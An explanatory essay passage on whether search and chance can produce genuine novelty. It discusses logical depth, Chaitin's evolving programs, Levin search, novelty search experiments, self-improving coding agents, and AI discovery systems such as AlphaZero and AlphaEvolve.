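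*conditions for OEE*, a blog post on open-ended evolution (the continuing production of novelty), describes a dispute about whether searching a fixed set of possibilities counts as creating anything. Some theorists think evolution only reveals novelty that was always possible, while others think living systems add new dimensions of possibility. The dispute makes little difference to how much luck a searcher needs to find ideas that can be written down, because those ideas are all on the list of possible strings of text. Boden's radically original ideas lie outside a particular set of rules, as the hinges of the suitcase lie outside the 10,000 codes, but "take a screwdriver to the hinges" is on the list of strings, and so is a textbook of non-Euclidean geometry. Both come so late that no machine working through the list in order would ever reach them.

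### Short descriptions that take long to work out

In the 1980s the American physicist Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth* as a measure of the work needed to produce an object. It is roughly the time that the shortest possible program, or one only slightly longer, takes to produce the object. A row of a million nines is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A list of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program more or less contains the list and only has to copy it out. A deep object has a short description, but reconstructing the object from that description takes a very long time.

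One proof shows how large this difference can be. The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple because 3² + 4² = 5². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers. Their programs used logic to reduce these to about a trillion cases and took about two days on 800 processors to rule them all out.

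The proof fills 200 terabytes. If the search program and the question fit into a million bytes, they describe the proof in one 200-millionth of its length. In Kolmogorov's sense, the proof then contains almost no information beyond what is already in the program and the question. Mathematicians still learned something they had not known and could not have worked out by hand. The proof is probably deep, but nobody has ruled out a much quicker way to produce it.

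Bennett also proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast process that tosses coins has only a small chance of doing so. So luck can rarely replace the long computation needed to produce a deep object. A deep object isn't necessarily valuable, though, because a long and pointless calculation can also produce one.

### The perpetual invention machine

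Eric Holloway, an American computer engineer, and Robert Marks, a professor of computer engineering, argue that machines cannot keep producing novelty. Both are associated with the Discovery Institute, an American organisation that promotes intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. In *Programmers*, an excerpt from a book published by the institute's press, Holloway and Marks (2024) conclude that an external source must have made the human mind. That is a reason to examine their argument closely, but it doesn't determine whether their mathematics is correct.

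Holloway tells the argument as a story in Mind Matters' *Could One Single Machine Invent Everything?*, in which an inventor tries to sell a king a machine that will invent forever. The king's adviser objects in five steps:

1. Every invention has a shortest recipe, and so does the machine itself. Suppose the machine's recipe has 100 lines, including the rules it uses to select good inventions.
2. Every invention is new, so its recipe contains at least one line that nobody could derive from the recipes for the others.
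3. The shortest recipe for 1,000 inventions together therefore has at least 1,000 lines.
4. But the machine produces all 1,000 inventions from a recipe of 100 lines, which is a contradiction.
5. So the machine can't keep inventing. If people are not machines, this limit doesn't apply to them.

The argument fails for the story's machine, which combines rules with quantum randomness. Random results count as input, and they can add new lines to the recipe for as long as the machine runs. The contradiction holds for a deterministic machine cut off from the world, because the 100 lines plus the number 1,000 completely describe everything the machine has made.

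The argument then works only if every invention must contain a line that nobody could derive. By this standard, Euclid invented nothing after writing down his axioms, and the proof about coloured numbers contains nothing new either, while a series of coin tosses would easily qualify as new. A more careful measure can discount noise by counting only the regular part of a description, but it would still exclude everything that follows from what is already there. Holloway and Marks have shown that a closed deterministic machine can't produce unlimited amounts of underivable information, which is a much weaker claim than that it can't invent.

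A fixed set of selection rules can accept a very wide range of things, although the adviser and the inventor also agree that it would confine the machine to a narrow range. For example, the rules for checking a proof don't change, and infinitely many theorems have proofs that satisfy them.

Holloway and Marks (2018) make a different claim, that no algorithm can detect unlimited novelty, and rely on a theorem of Chaitin's. In *An Algorithmic God*, Chaitin (2015) treats a mathematical theory as a program that prints all its theorems one by one, and holds that a theory of *N* bits can't prove that any string longer than *N* bits is incompressible. To see roughly why, suppose a theory takes 10,000 bits to state and proves that no program under a million bits can print some particular string. A program of little more than 10,000 bits could then go through the theorems, find the first one of this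 kind and print the string it mentions. That theorem would be false, so a theory that proves only true statements can't contain one like it.

An observer who follows fixed rules therefore can't confirm that complexity has risen beyond a certain level, but a machine may still produce complexity above that level. Ten million coin tosses will almost certainly produce a string with a complexity near ten million bits, even though no 10,000-bit theory can prove that the string is that complex. Holloway overlooks this difference between producing and confirming complexity in Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020), where he cites the same paper as proof that algorithms can't *generate* endless novelty.

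*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2018) uses measures of complexity that give random objects a low score. By these measures, a computable system can reach complex states over time, but no general procedure can find them.

One observation does support Holloway and Marks. Programs that imitate evolution have tended to stop producing interesting results after a while, which researchers call the novelty plateau. O'Reilly's *Open-endedness*, an older essay, reported that no such program had shown any of natural evolution's endless creativity. But the limit on complexity is a poor explanation for the plateau, because a program that prints ever longer proofs is under the same limit and never runs out of theorems.

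Holloway concludes that the human mind can't be a computer program, because computers "only regurgitate" while people have original ideas. To support this, he would have to show that people produce unlimited underivable novelty, which no algorithm could detect according to his own theorem. People also take in information from their surroundings all their lives, so the limit on a closed machine doesn't apply to them even if their brains are deterministic.

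Holloway and Marks use a different calculation in the 2024 excerpt. Random typing could not produce a meaningful phrase of a few hundred letters even with the resources of the whole universe, and from this they infer that a brain produced by evolution couldn't be creative. The calculation applies to a typist who starts from scratch every time, but a writer chooses among words and phrases she already knows, and evolution keeps partial successes.

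### Chaitin's evolving programs

*To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) presents a model that compares starting from scratch with building on earlier success. The model has a single "organism", a program that calculates a whole number and stops. The larger the number, the fitter the organism. The goal is the *Busy Beaver* number, BB(*N*), the largest number that any program of at most *N* bits can print. BB(*N*) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

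A mutation in the model is itself a program, which takes the organism and prints a new one. A mutation of *k* bits has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, so simple changes are more common than complicated ones. The new organism replaces the old one only if it is fitter. Chaitin compared three ways to choose the mutations:

| How the mutations are chosen | Tries needed to reach about BB(*N*) | For *N* = 100, ignoring constant factors |
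|---|---|---|
| By an ideal designer | about *N* | 100 |
| At random, building on earlier successes | between *N*² and *N*³ | 10,000 to 1 million |
| By exhaustive search, starting from scratch each time | about 2ᴺ | 10³⁰ |

Exhaustive search succeeds when a single random mutation happens to output the best program of *N* bits without using the existing organism. That mutation is about *N* bits long, so it occurs about once in 2ᴺ tries.

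The ideal designer instead improves an estimate of Ω (omega), the probability that a program stops if its bits are chosen by coin tosses. Each organism contains an estimate of Ω. It runs all possible programs side by side, adding up the probabilities of those that have stopped, until the total reaches its estimate. It then prints how many programs have stopped. As the estimate approaches Ω, the organism has to run until slower and slower programs stop, and the number it prints becomes enormous. If the estimate is above Ω, the total never reaches it and the organism runs forever.

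In a simplified version, the designer raises the estimate by a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, keeping each increase only if the estimate stays below Ω. If Ω were 0.65, he would accept 0.5, reject 0.75, accept 0.625 and reject 0.6875. Each try determines one more binary digit, so *N* digits take *N* tries.

Random mutation uses the same kind of change. An instruction to add 2⁻ᵏ to the estimate takes few bits because it only has to specify *k*, so it turns up after somewhat more than *k* tries. The waits for every *k* from 1 to *N* add up to slightly more than *N*² tries. Changes that come in the wrong order do no harm, because the process rejects any change that makes the organism less fit.

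This process doesn't need randomness. A fixed schedule could try the first change, then the first and second, then the first three, and so on. It would take 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 attempts to try the first 100 in the right order. The designer's list is also fixed, but he needs only 100 attempts because he already knows which kind of change is useful.

All three methods need a way to tell whether a mutated program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide this, as Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* explains. Chaitin therefore gives the model an *oracle*, an imaginary device that always answers correctly. The limit on complexity shows why no computer could replace it. The designer's method takes only a few lines to write down, apart from the oracle's answers. If a computer could work out those answers, a short program could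 print a number close to BB(*N*), but by definition only programs of about *N* bits can print numbers that large.

So the new information in the model comes from the evaluator, even when mutations are random. Chaitin notes that each answer from the oracle supplies one bit and that nobody could compress the sequence of answers. Real searchers have no such oracle, but experiments also supply facts they couldn't have calculated from what they already knew.

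On its face the model favours Kruel's supporters more than his opponents, since blind variation comes surprisingly close to ideal design. But its mutations are far more powerful than copying errors in DNA, because each one can carry out any calculation. Chaitin calls it questionable to use the oracle to weed out mutations that never finish, and he has not proved that random evolution must be slower than design. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* (2018) describes the model as a random walk through the space of software and reports that Chaitin published a book on it in 2012. The model still shows how much a searcher gains by keeping its partial successes. For *N* = 100, keeping them saves a factor of at least 10²⁴, while replacing blind cumulative search with ideal design saves a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

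### Trying every program

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a method of search that needs neither randomness nor an oracle. It works for any problem whose solutions a computer can check, and it goes through rounds numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. In round *k*, run every program of up to *k* bits for a limited time. A program of *L* bits gets 2ᵏ⁻ᴸ steps, so each extra bit of length halves its time.
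2. Check whatever the programs print, and stop if something solves the problem.
3. Otherwise start the next round, in which every program gets twice as long.

A program that never stops only uses up its share of the time, so the searcher doesn't have to know in advance which programs will stop. With a suitable programming language, round *k* takes at most 2ᵏ steps in total, not counting the checking. Suppose a program of 10 bits would solve the problem in 1,024 steps. It gets that many steps in round 20. By the end of that round, the search has used at most about two million steps, some 2,000 times as many as the program needs.

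In general, the search takes about 2ᴸ times as long as a successful program of *L* bits. This factor stays the same however large the problem is, so in theory no method is faster by more than a constant factor. In practice, the constant is usually too large for the search to be useful. A program of 100 bits is about as long as a dozen typed characters, and 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. If the right program takes one second, Levin's search could take about three trillion times the present age of the universe on the same computer. A random guess at the 100 bits would have one chance in 10³⁰ of being right, so the search removes the need for extreme luck but could take far too long to finish.

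Knowledge can shorten the search by making useful programs shorter to describe. Suppose a searcher has a library of known methods and can write the 100-bit program as a combination of them in only 40 bits. The factor falls from 10³⁰ to about 10¹², and a million computers could finish in under two weeks. A poorly chosen library would make the search longer.

Levin's search answers Lovelace's objection in principle, because the person who orders the search doesn't need to know the solution or how to find it. But that person does need a test that the machine can apply, so the method doesn't help with unknown unknowns.

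## Can search towards a goal find what nobody knew to look for?

Levin's search needs only a way to check whether a candidate is a solution, but a yes-or-no check doesn't show which failed candidates came closer. Most practical search programs therefore score partial progress as well. A program that designs a walking robot might keep the designs that get furthest before falling over. But lunging forward may get a robot further than a clumsy first step, so the program can end up improving the lunge instead of finding a way to walk. Computer scientists call a problem *deceptive* if the steps that look like progress lead away from the solution.

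A Chinese finger trap is deceptive in the same way. The woven tube tightens when people pull their fingers apart, and they can only get free by first pushing their fingers together. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses the trap to illustrate a general problem, which is that a score for progress usually rewards candidates for being close to the goal, but the stepping stones may be far from it. The more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to know in advance what the stepping stones look like. Fitness valleys cause a similar problem in biology.

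### Rewarding whatever is different

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then computer scientists at the University of Central Florida, proposed a method that ignores the goal when it chooses what to build on. They called it *novelty search*, and it works like this:

1. Generate a population of candidates and let each one act.
2. Describe each candidate's behaviour with a few numbers. For a robot in a maze, these could be the coordinates of the place where it stops.
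3. Compare this behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier ones. The average distance to the nearest few is the candidate's novelty score.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Let the most novel candidates reproduce, with mutations, and repeat.

The program checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only so that it knows when to stop. In symbols, the novelty of a candidate *x* is

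*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + dist(*x*, *μ*₂) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*ₖ)],

where *μ*₁ to *μ*ₖ are the *k* nearest behaviours. Suppose *k* is 3 and "dist" is the square of the ordinary distance, as it was in Lehman and Stanley's mazes. A robot that stops 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. A robot that stops 10, 10 and 20 units away scores 200, so the program will prefer to breed from it.

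This can be faster than trying everything. There are endless ways to wire up a robot so that it drives into the nearest wall, but all of these robots end up in about the same place, so only the first few score well. Later robots have to get round the wall to end up somewhere new. The method avoids candidates that hardly differ from earlier ones, much like trying every fifth number on the dial lock.

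### Forty runs in a maze

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search in two mazes, using a simulated robot with six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the rough direction of the goal. They evolved the small neural network that steered the robot, starting with simple networks and gradually adding connections. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal. In the harder maze, robots had to pass through areas much further from the goal before they could reach it.

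They compared three ways of choosing which robots would reproduce and kept everything else the same. Each run could use up to 250,000 evaluations, each of which was one robot's attempt at the maze.

| How the program chose parents | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| By closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs succeeded, after 56,334 evaluations on average | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
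| By novelty | 40 of 40, after 18,274 evaluations | 39 of 40, after 35,109 evaluations | 5 of 100 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

In another passage, the paper gives four successes instead of three for choosing robots by how near they came to the exit in the hard maze. With either count, this method worked no better there than choosing robots at random.

All three versions of the program mutated their networks in the same blind way. If novelty search had succeeded because of extra randomness, random selection should have done at least as well, but it solved the hard maze only about a tenth as often. The experiment is therefore evidence about goals and gives little support to chance. Novelty search has a definite aim at every step, to reach somewhere new, and like the explorer with the notebook it uses a record of past attempts to avoid repeating them.

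Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search had a smaller advantage on a harder task, in which a two-legged robot had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when the program selected for distance. The best robot covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with selection for distance.

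### Someone has to decide what counts as different

A measure of novelty is also a chosen goal. Lehman and Stanley recorded where each robot stopped, which made sense because they knew position matters in a maze. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, point out that the direction a robot faces at the end would be a useless measure, since a robot could face every direction by turning on the spot.

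Lehman and Stanley also tried other versions of the measure. When they recorded only a robot's distance from the exit, the program solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because it treated robots in different parts of the maze as alike if they were equally far from the exit. The measure's precision mattered much less. The search still worked when they divided the maze into 16 squares and recorded only the square where each robot finished, but it took about 117,000 evaluations. Recording 200 points along each robot's path did no noticeable harm.

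So the measure of novelty gives the searcher some information about the problem, which makes the search partly sighted. Choosing such a measure takes much less knowledge than listing the right stepping stones. But someone facing an unknown unknown may not know which features to record.

Novelty search can also wander. Without the two outer walls, a robot could drive off into empty space in endless slightly different directions, and each would count as new. The difference between five successes and two in 100 runs is small enough to be a coincidence. Lehman and Stanley accept that the method may fail when nothing in the environment limits what a candidate can do. They don't claim it is generally better than pursuing a goal, and they suggest using a goal to refine whatever it finds.

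### Pictures that nobody planned

Stanley's best-known evidence against goals comes from Picbreeder, a website that, like Sims's and Latham's programs, lets people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. Visitors see 15 pictures at a time and can publish their results for others to develop further. One line of pictures led to a convincing skull after 74 generations and another to a butterfly after 90, although the visitors had no set goal.

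Brian Woolley and Stanley then made the finished skull the goal of an automated search that used the same evolutionary algorithm. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) recounts that the search failed in all 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each. They attribute the failure to deception, meaning that a program that rewards resemblance to a skull discards the pictures that could lead to one if those pictures look like something else.

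Stanley and Lehman (2015), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, apply the argument to human culture. Jazz and blues led to rock and roll, but no musician in the early twentieth century was trying to invent it. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, give the example of YouTube, which began as a video dating site. If great discoveries depend on stepping stones that nobody can identify beforehand, people who pursue only what seems to lead towards a goal will miss many of those discoveries.

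Picbreeder is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Woolley and Stanley chose the skull as a target after visitors had already found it. The visitors might have been just as pleased with many other pictures, and a new group would probably find something attractive but not the same skull. The count of 74 generations also leaves out the lines of pictures that led elsewhere. A fairer test would have both the visitors and the program look for a particular picture, or have both look for anything interesting.

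This is a serious limitation for someone who needs a cure for a particular disease. It matters less for unknown unknowns, where the searcher has no target. A visitor can recognise a skull and find it interesting without having looked for one, so her interest works as an evaluator even for questions nobody has asked. This partly solves the harder version of Meno's puzzle, though she may still need luck to come across the right pictures. Budd and Scarfe accept that people stumble on things, but they deny that creativity is random, because a person's understanding shapes the paths along which they stumble.

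### Human judgement in the maze

Woolley and Stanley also tested whether people could help novelty search choose its stepping stones. Six people with experience of evolutionary algorithms each bred five solutions to each of the two mazes, for a total of 30 runs per maze. They looked at the paths of 12 robots at a time and picked the promising ones. They could then breed from these robots directly, start a short novelty search from them, or start a search towards the goal.

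In the hard maze, they needed 7,481 evaluations on average and made about 32 choices per run. Novelty search alone needed 33,320. Ordinary search towards the goal succeeded in only four of 30 runs.

The participants could see the whole maze, so Woolley and Stanley tested whether knowing the route explained their success. They added a search that rewarded robots for passing marked points along the correct route. It needed 26,954 evaluations, more than three times as many as the participants did, so knowing the route can't be the whole explanation. Woolley and Stanley think the participants also noticed subtler signs, such as unnecessary loops in a robot's path.

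The search with marked points did about as well as novelty search because its score rewarded the right intermediate steps, so having a goal was not the problem. Stanley's argument is therefore strongest when nobody knows those steps, which is the usual situation in research. The human results suggest that a knowledgeable searcher can sometimes recognise good intermediate steps without being able to state a rule for finding them. But all six participants knew where the exit was, so the experiment doesn't show how well people choose when they don't know what there is to find.

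### New, but also learnable

The robots that drove off into empty space kept producing novelty of a trivial kind. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to exclude such cases. They call a system *open-ended* if an observer finds the series of things it produces both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting item number *T* after seeing the first *t* items, and let E stand for the average over any randomness. The two conditions are then:

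- **Novel:** for any *t* and any later item *T*, there is a still later item *T*′ that is harder to predict, so E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- **Learnable:** seeing more of the series makes any given later item easier to predict, so E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

A good textbook meets both conditions until it ends. A student who has read three chapters will find chapter ten harder to predict than chapter five, but chapter ten becomes easier to predict once she has read the first nine.

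Noise doesn't meet the definition, but the reason depends on the kind of noise. If a television shows only random dots, an observer can learn that every pattern is equally likely. After that, tomorrow's dots are no harder to predict than today's, so the series is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching to a random new channel, each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the series is not learnable. The definition also excludes a list of coin tosses, which scores high on Kolmogorov complexity.

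Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs one aircraft after another. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, an engineering student could learn a great deal, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new in them. They count AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as open-ended because it kept finding strong moves that experts thought unlikely and that people could learn from. But AlphaGo never left the fixed space of Go, so this kind of open-endedness doesn't require radical originality in Boden's sense. It doesn't require randomness either, because a deterministic program can qualify if the observer can't predict its next result.

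A system can also stop being open-ended. Google DeepMind's AdA learned to solve simulated tasks with 25 billion possible variations, but its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues argued that a language model trained on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended, because an observer who had learned the whole collection would eventually stop being surprised by the model. They thought such a model could be part of an open-ended system if the system tested its ideas against outside evidence.

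### Programs that keep their old versions

Stepping stones also matter for an AI that improves its own design. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved the change would help. Nobody found a practical way to produce such proofs. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025).

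Their system starts with a single *coding agent*, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent changes its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. An archive keeps the versions that run and can still edit code, so the system can return to an old version and develop it in another direction. The language model and the rules for managing the archive stay the same.

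*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a score of 50.0 per cent for the full system and interprets this as confirmation that the system needs its archive. Key improvements came through lower-scoring versions, which a program that kept only its best version would have discarded. This supports Stanley's view of stepping stones, but the system still searched towards a goal, because it tested its agents on a benchmark.

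Comparing a system with and without an archive can also exaggerate the value of low-scoring versions. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor that can also edit its method of making improvements. In the paper's control without an archive, each new version replaces the last, so one bad edit can spoil all later versions. The archive may therefore help partly by letting the system undo mistakes. A control that always returned to the best version so far would separate this benefit from the value of keeping low-scoring versions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this successor and a similar system with gains in several fields.

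Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to identify stepping stones more directly. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it uses a measure based on an agent's *clade*, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore be valuable if its descendants do well. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* mentions a proof that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that value, because it depends on how descendants that don't exist yet will perform. Work on such systems continued with *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), in which agents share experience, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026).

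### Uses that nobody could list

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argue, more radically, that some novelties lie outside any space of possibilities that anyone could describe beforehand. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or prop up a window. In their view, no rule generates all its possible uses, because a use depends on what else is around and on what someone needs. Kauffman applies the same argument to organs such as the swim bladder, which helps a fish stay at a constant depth and which he traces to the lungs of earlier fish. Someone who had seen only the lungs could not have listed all the functions they might later acquire. Without a full list of possibilities, nobody can say how probable each one is.

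The argument that uses can't be completely listed is persuasive, but a searcher can discover a new use without such a list. The candidates it tries can be fixed while their uses remain open. Evolution varied DNA sequences, which anyone can list in principle, and the water determined whether the resulting organ helped a fish float. In the same way, a machine could try different movements with a screwdriver and discover that one of them opens the suitcase, even if "remove the hinges" was not among its options. The machine may need a great many attempts.

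*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, however much it edits itself or enlarges its archive, stays within what a fixed procedure could simulate with the same resources, including the language model and the feedback from tests. This limits what the system can compute, but a fixed procedure can still find things its designers never thought of, as McCune's program did with the Robbins problem. The result is therefore weaker support for Kauffman and Roli than it first appears.

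Kauffman and Roli's argument applies more strongly to a search run entirely in simulation. If the programmers leave out buoyancy, no simulated lung will become a swim bladder. A machine that tests its ideas in the physical world does not have this limitation, because effects the programmers left out can still appear in its tests.

### Replacing a framework

*Designing AI for Disruptive Science* (Djajadikerta, 2026) argues that current AI predicts well within a scientific framework but is not set up to replace one. Its main example is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London and found more on low ground. Farr blamed bad air that collected there, but the real cause was the contaminated Thames, which was closer to the low districts. An AI trained on his records could have predicted the next outbreak but could not have discovered a waterborne microbe, because nobody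 had recorded one.

This shows a limit of Farr's data, and a person who had nothing else to go on would have faced it too. Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch had microscopes and culture dishes. The example is therefore a good argument for letting machines perform experiments, but it is weak evidence that they can't form new concepts. Djajadikerta's better evidence is a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems, which predicted orbits accurately without acquiring any representation of gravity. The data contained what the model needed to represent gravity, but training rewarded accurate predictions, which the model could make from a patchwork of regularities.

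He also mentions a study of 41 million research papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish more but collectively cover about 5 per cent less ground. They may cover less because they choose problems with plenty of data, so the study is weak evidence about what AI could do with other problems.

His strongest objection is that an automated scientist has to judge its own ideas, and if it judges them by their consistency with accepted science, it will tend to reject the ideas that would replace accepted science. A reader replied on the website of Asimov Press, which published the essay, that an AI could check whether a new framework explains more of the data than the old one. This would often work, but Djajadikerta's account of relativity shows why it isn't always enough. Hendrik Lorentz's and Albert Einstein's theories at first explained the known measurements about equally well,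 although Lorentz kept the ether, an invisible medium supposed to carry light, and Einstein did without it. Einstein's theory proved more fruitful only later.

A preference for simple theories might have favoured Einstein's theory over Lorentz's, and Djajadikerta describes programs that already look for the simplest equation that fits a set of data. One of them, AI Feynman, recovered all 100 equations in a test based on Richard Feynman's physics lectures, compared with 71 for earlier software. But these were known equations, and people had already chosen the relevant variables. Simplicity can also mislead. J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model of the atom was simple and fitted what physicists knew at the time, but it turned out to be wrong. A searcher with an archive could keep both Lorentz's and Einstein's theories, work out where their predictions differ and wait for an experiment to test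 the difference.

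## How much do AI systems that test their own ideas rely on chance?

A computer can test a chess move, a piece of code or a formal proof immediately, whereas a decisive experiment on a new theory in physics may be years away. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks such testing makes some AI systems capable of discovery. In remarks reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he divides discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention. This is close to Campbell's 1960 proposal, except that Sutton does not insist that the variation is blind.

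Sutton criticizes ordinary generative AI for producing variants without testing them, so that a good new idea gets lost among the bad ones. He makes exceptions for systems such as AlphaGo, the proof-writing program AlphaProof and the coding assistant Claude Code, because their attempts can be evaluated by winning a game, checking a proof or passing a test. The Decoder adds that nobody yet knows how far this approach extends beyond tasks with clear tests. In tasks that have them, chance can enter when a system generates variants, and occasionally when the variants are evaluated.

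### A move that people would hardly ever play

AlphaGo first learned from records of human games. One of its neural networks estimated how likely a human expert was to play each legal move, and another estimated who was winning. The program then improved by playing against itself, and during a match it searched ahead from the current position. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators and turned out to be strong.

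AlphaGo had put the chance that a human would play this move at about one in 10,000. This figure describes human habits, though people sometimes take it as a measure of AlphaGo's luck. The program played the move because its look-ahead search rated it highly. In Yudkowsky's terms, the move was near the top of the preference ordering but about 13.3 bits down a human player's search ordering, as far down as the burning vehicle was for his engineer.

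In 2017 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which used no human games at all. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, which is what Kruel had asked in 2011 why no program had done. AlphaZero's neural network starts with random settings, so at first its judgement is worthless. It then improves like this:

1. From the current position, the program explores possible continuations, about 800 for each move during training.
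2. At each new position, the network estimates who will win and gives every legal move a probability.
3. After the 800 explorations, the program plays one of the moves it explored most.
4. When the game is over, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the final result.

To decide which move to explore next, the program calculates a score for each one and takes the highest:

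*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the average result of the move so far, *P* is the probability the network gives it, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries for all moves, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and *N* is 400. A favourite with *Q* = 0.50, *P* = 0.6 and 300 tries scores about 0.54. A neglected move with *Q* = 0.45, *P* = 0.05 and five tries scores about 0.62, so the program tries the neglected move next. The program explores without randomness, using a record of what it has already tried.

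AlphaZero uses random numbers in training. At the start of each search, it replaces a quarter of the probability the network gives each move with noise. If the network gives a move one chance in 10,000 and the noise gives it 20 per cent, the combined probability is 0.75 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 5 per cent. If the move looks about as good as the others, it will then get around 40 of the search's 800 explorations instead of probably none. The program also chooses which move to play partly at random, favouring those it explored most. Without any randomness, the network would play the same game against itself until training changed it.

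The noise is blind, because it raises the probability of considering good and bad moves alike. But if one of those moves does well, training makes the network more likely to consider similar moves later, even without noise. In matches, AlphaZero played without the noise and normally chose the move it had explored most. After nine hours of training, during which it played 44 million games against itself, it won 155 and lost six of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs.

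AlphaZero succeeded because it could generalise from the 44 million games it played. That number, which no human could match, is the best argument that it relied on luck, and some of what it learned must have begun with a lucky draw of noise. But chess has so many possible games that 44 million blind attempts would have covered almost none of them.

An earlier use of randomness turned out to be unnecessary. The 2016 version of AlphaGo evaluated positions partly by playing them out to the end with quick, partly random moves. The later AlphaGo Zero used only its neural network's evaluations and beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none. Its designers had changed other things too, so the score does not measure the effect of dropping the random playouts.

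### Language models that edit programs

In December 2023 Google DeepMind applied a similar approach to mathematics with FunSearch, which uses a language model to rewrite part of a program and keeps the versions that score well. Its best-known result concerns a problem that can be described with the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three versions, which makes 81 cards. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. Mathematicians call a collection with no such trio a *cap set*. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest known cap set had 496 of them until FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512.

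AlphaEvolve followed in 2025 and can edit much longer programs. As *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains, a user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and a scoring function that AlphaEvolve cannot change. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It selects programs from a database of earlier attempts.
2. A language model reads them and proposes changes.
3. The scoring function runs the new programs and grades them.
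4. The best ones go into the database.

AlphaEvolve can keep its database from filling up with near-copies of one program by maintaining several separate populations, called islands, or by saving the best program of each of many types, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The language model itself does not learn from the attempts. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with systems that adjust their model's settings for each problem.

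Random numbers help determine which old programs the model is given and which words it writes. The programs may also use random numbers, for instance to choose starting positions for a set of points. But the model's changes depend on the problem, unlike mutations in DNA. The model's input includes the problem description, the existing code and usually the scores, and the model was trained on a vast amount of other people's code. In Kronfeldner's terms, there is a good deal of coupling between the changes that would help and the changes the model proposes.

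Google DeepMind reports that FunSearch used millions of samples from its language model, while the later system, AlphaEvolve, needed only thousands. The two systems worked on different problems, and AlphaEvolve gave its model more context, so this is not a controlled experiment. Still, we would expect a drop this large if AlphaEvolve's proposals were much better informed.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tested the system on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. For many problems, they had it write search programs rather than solutions. One proposal from the language model could then start a low-compute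 search through millions of candidates, so the system combined a few well-informed guesses with many crude ones.

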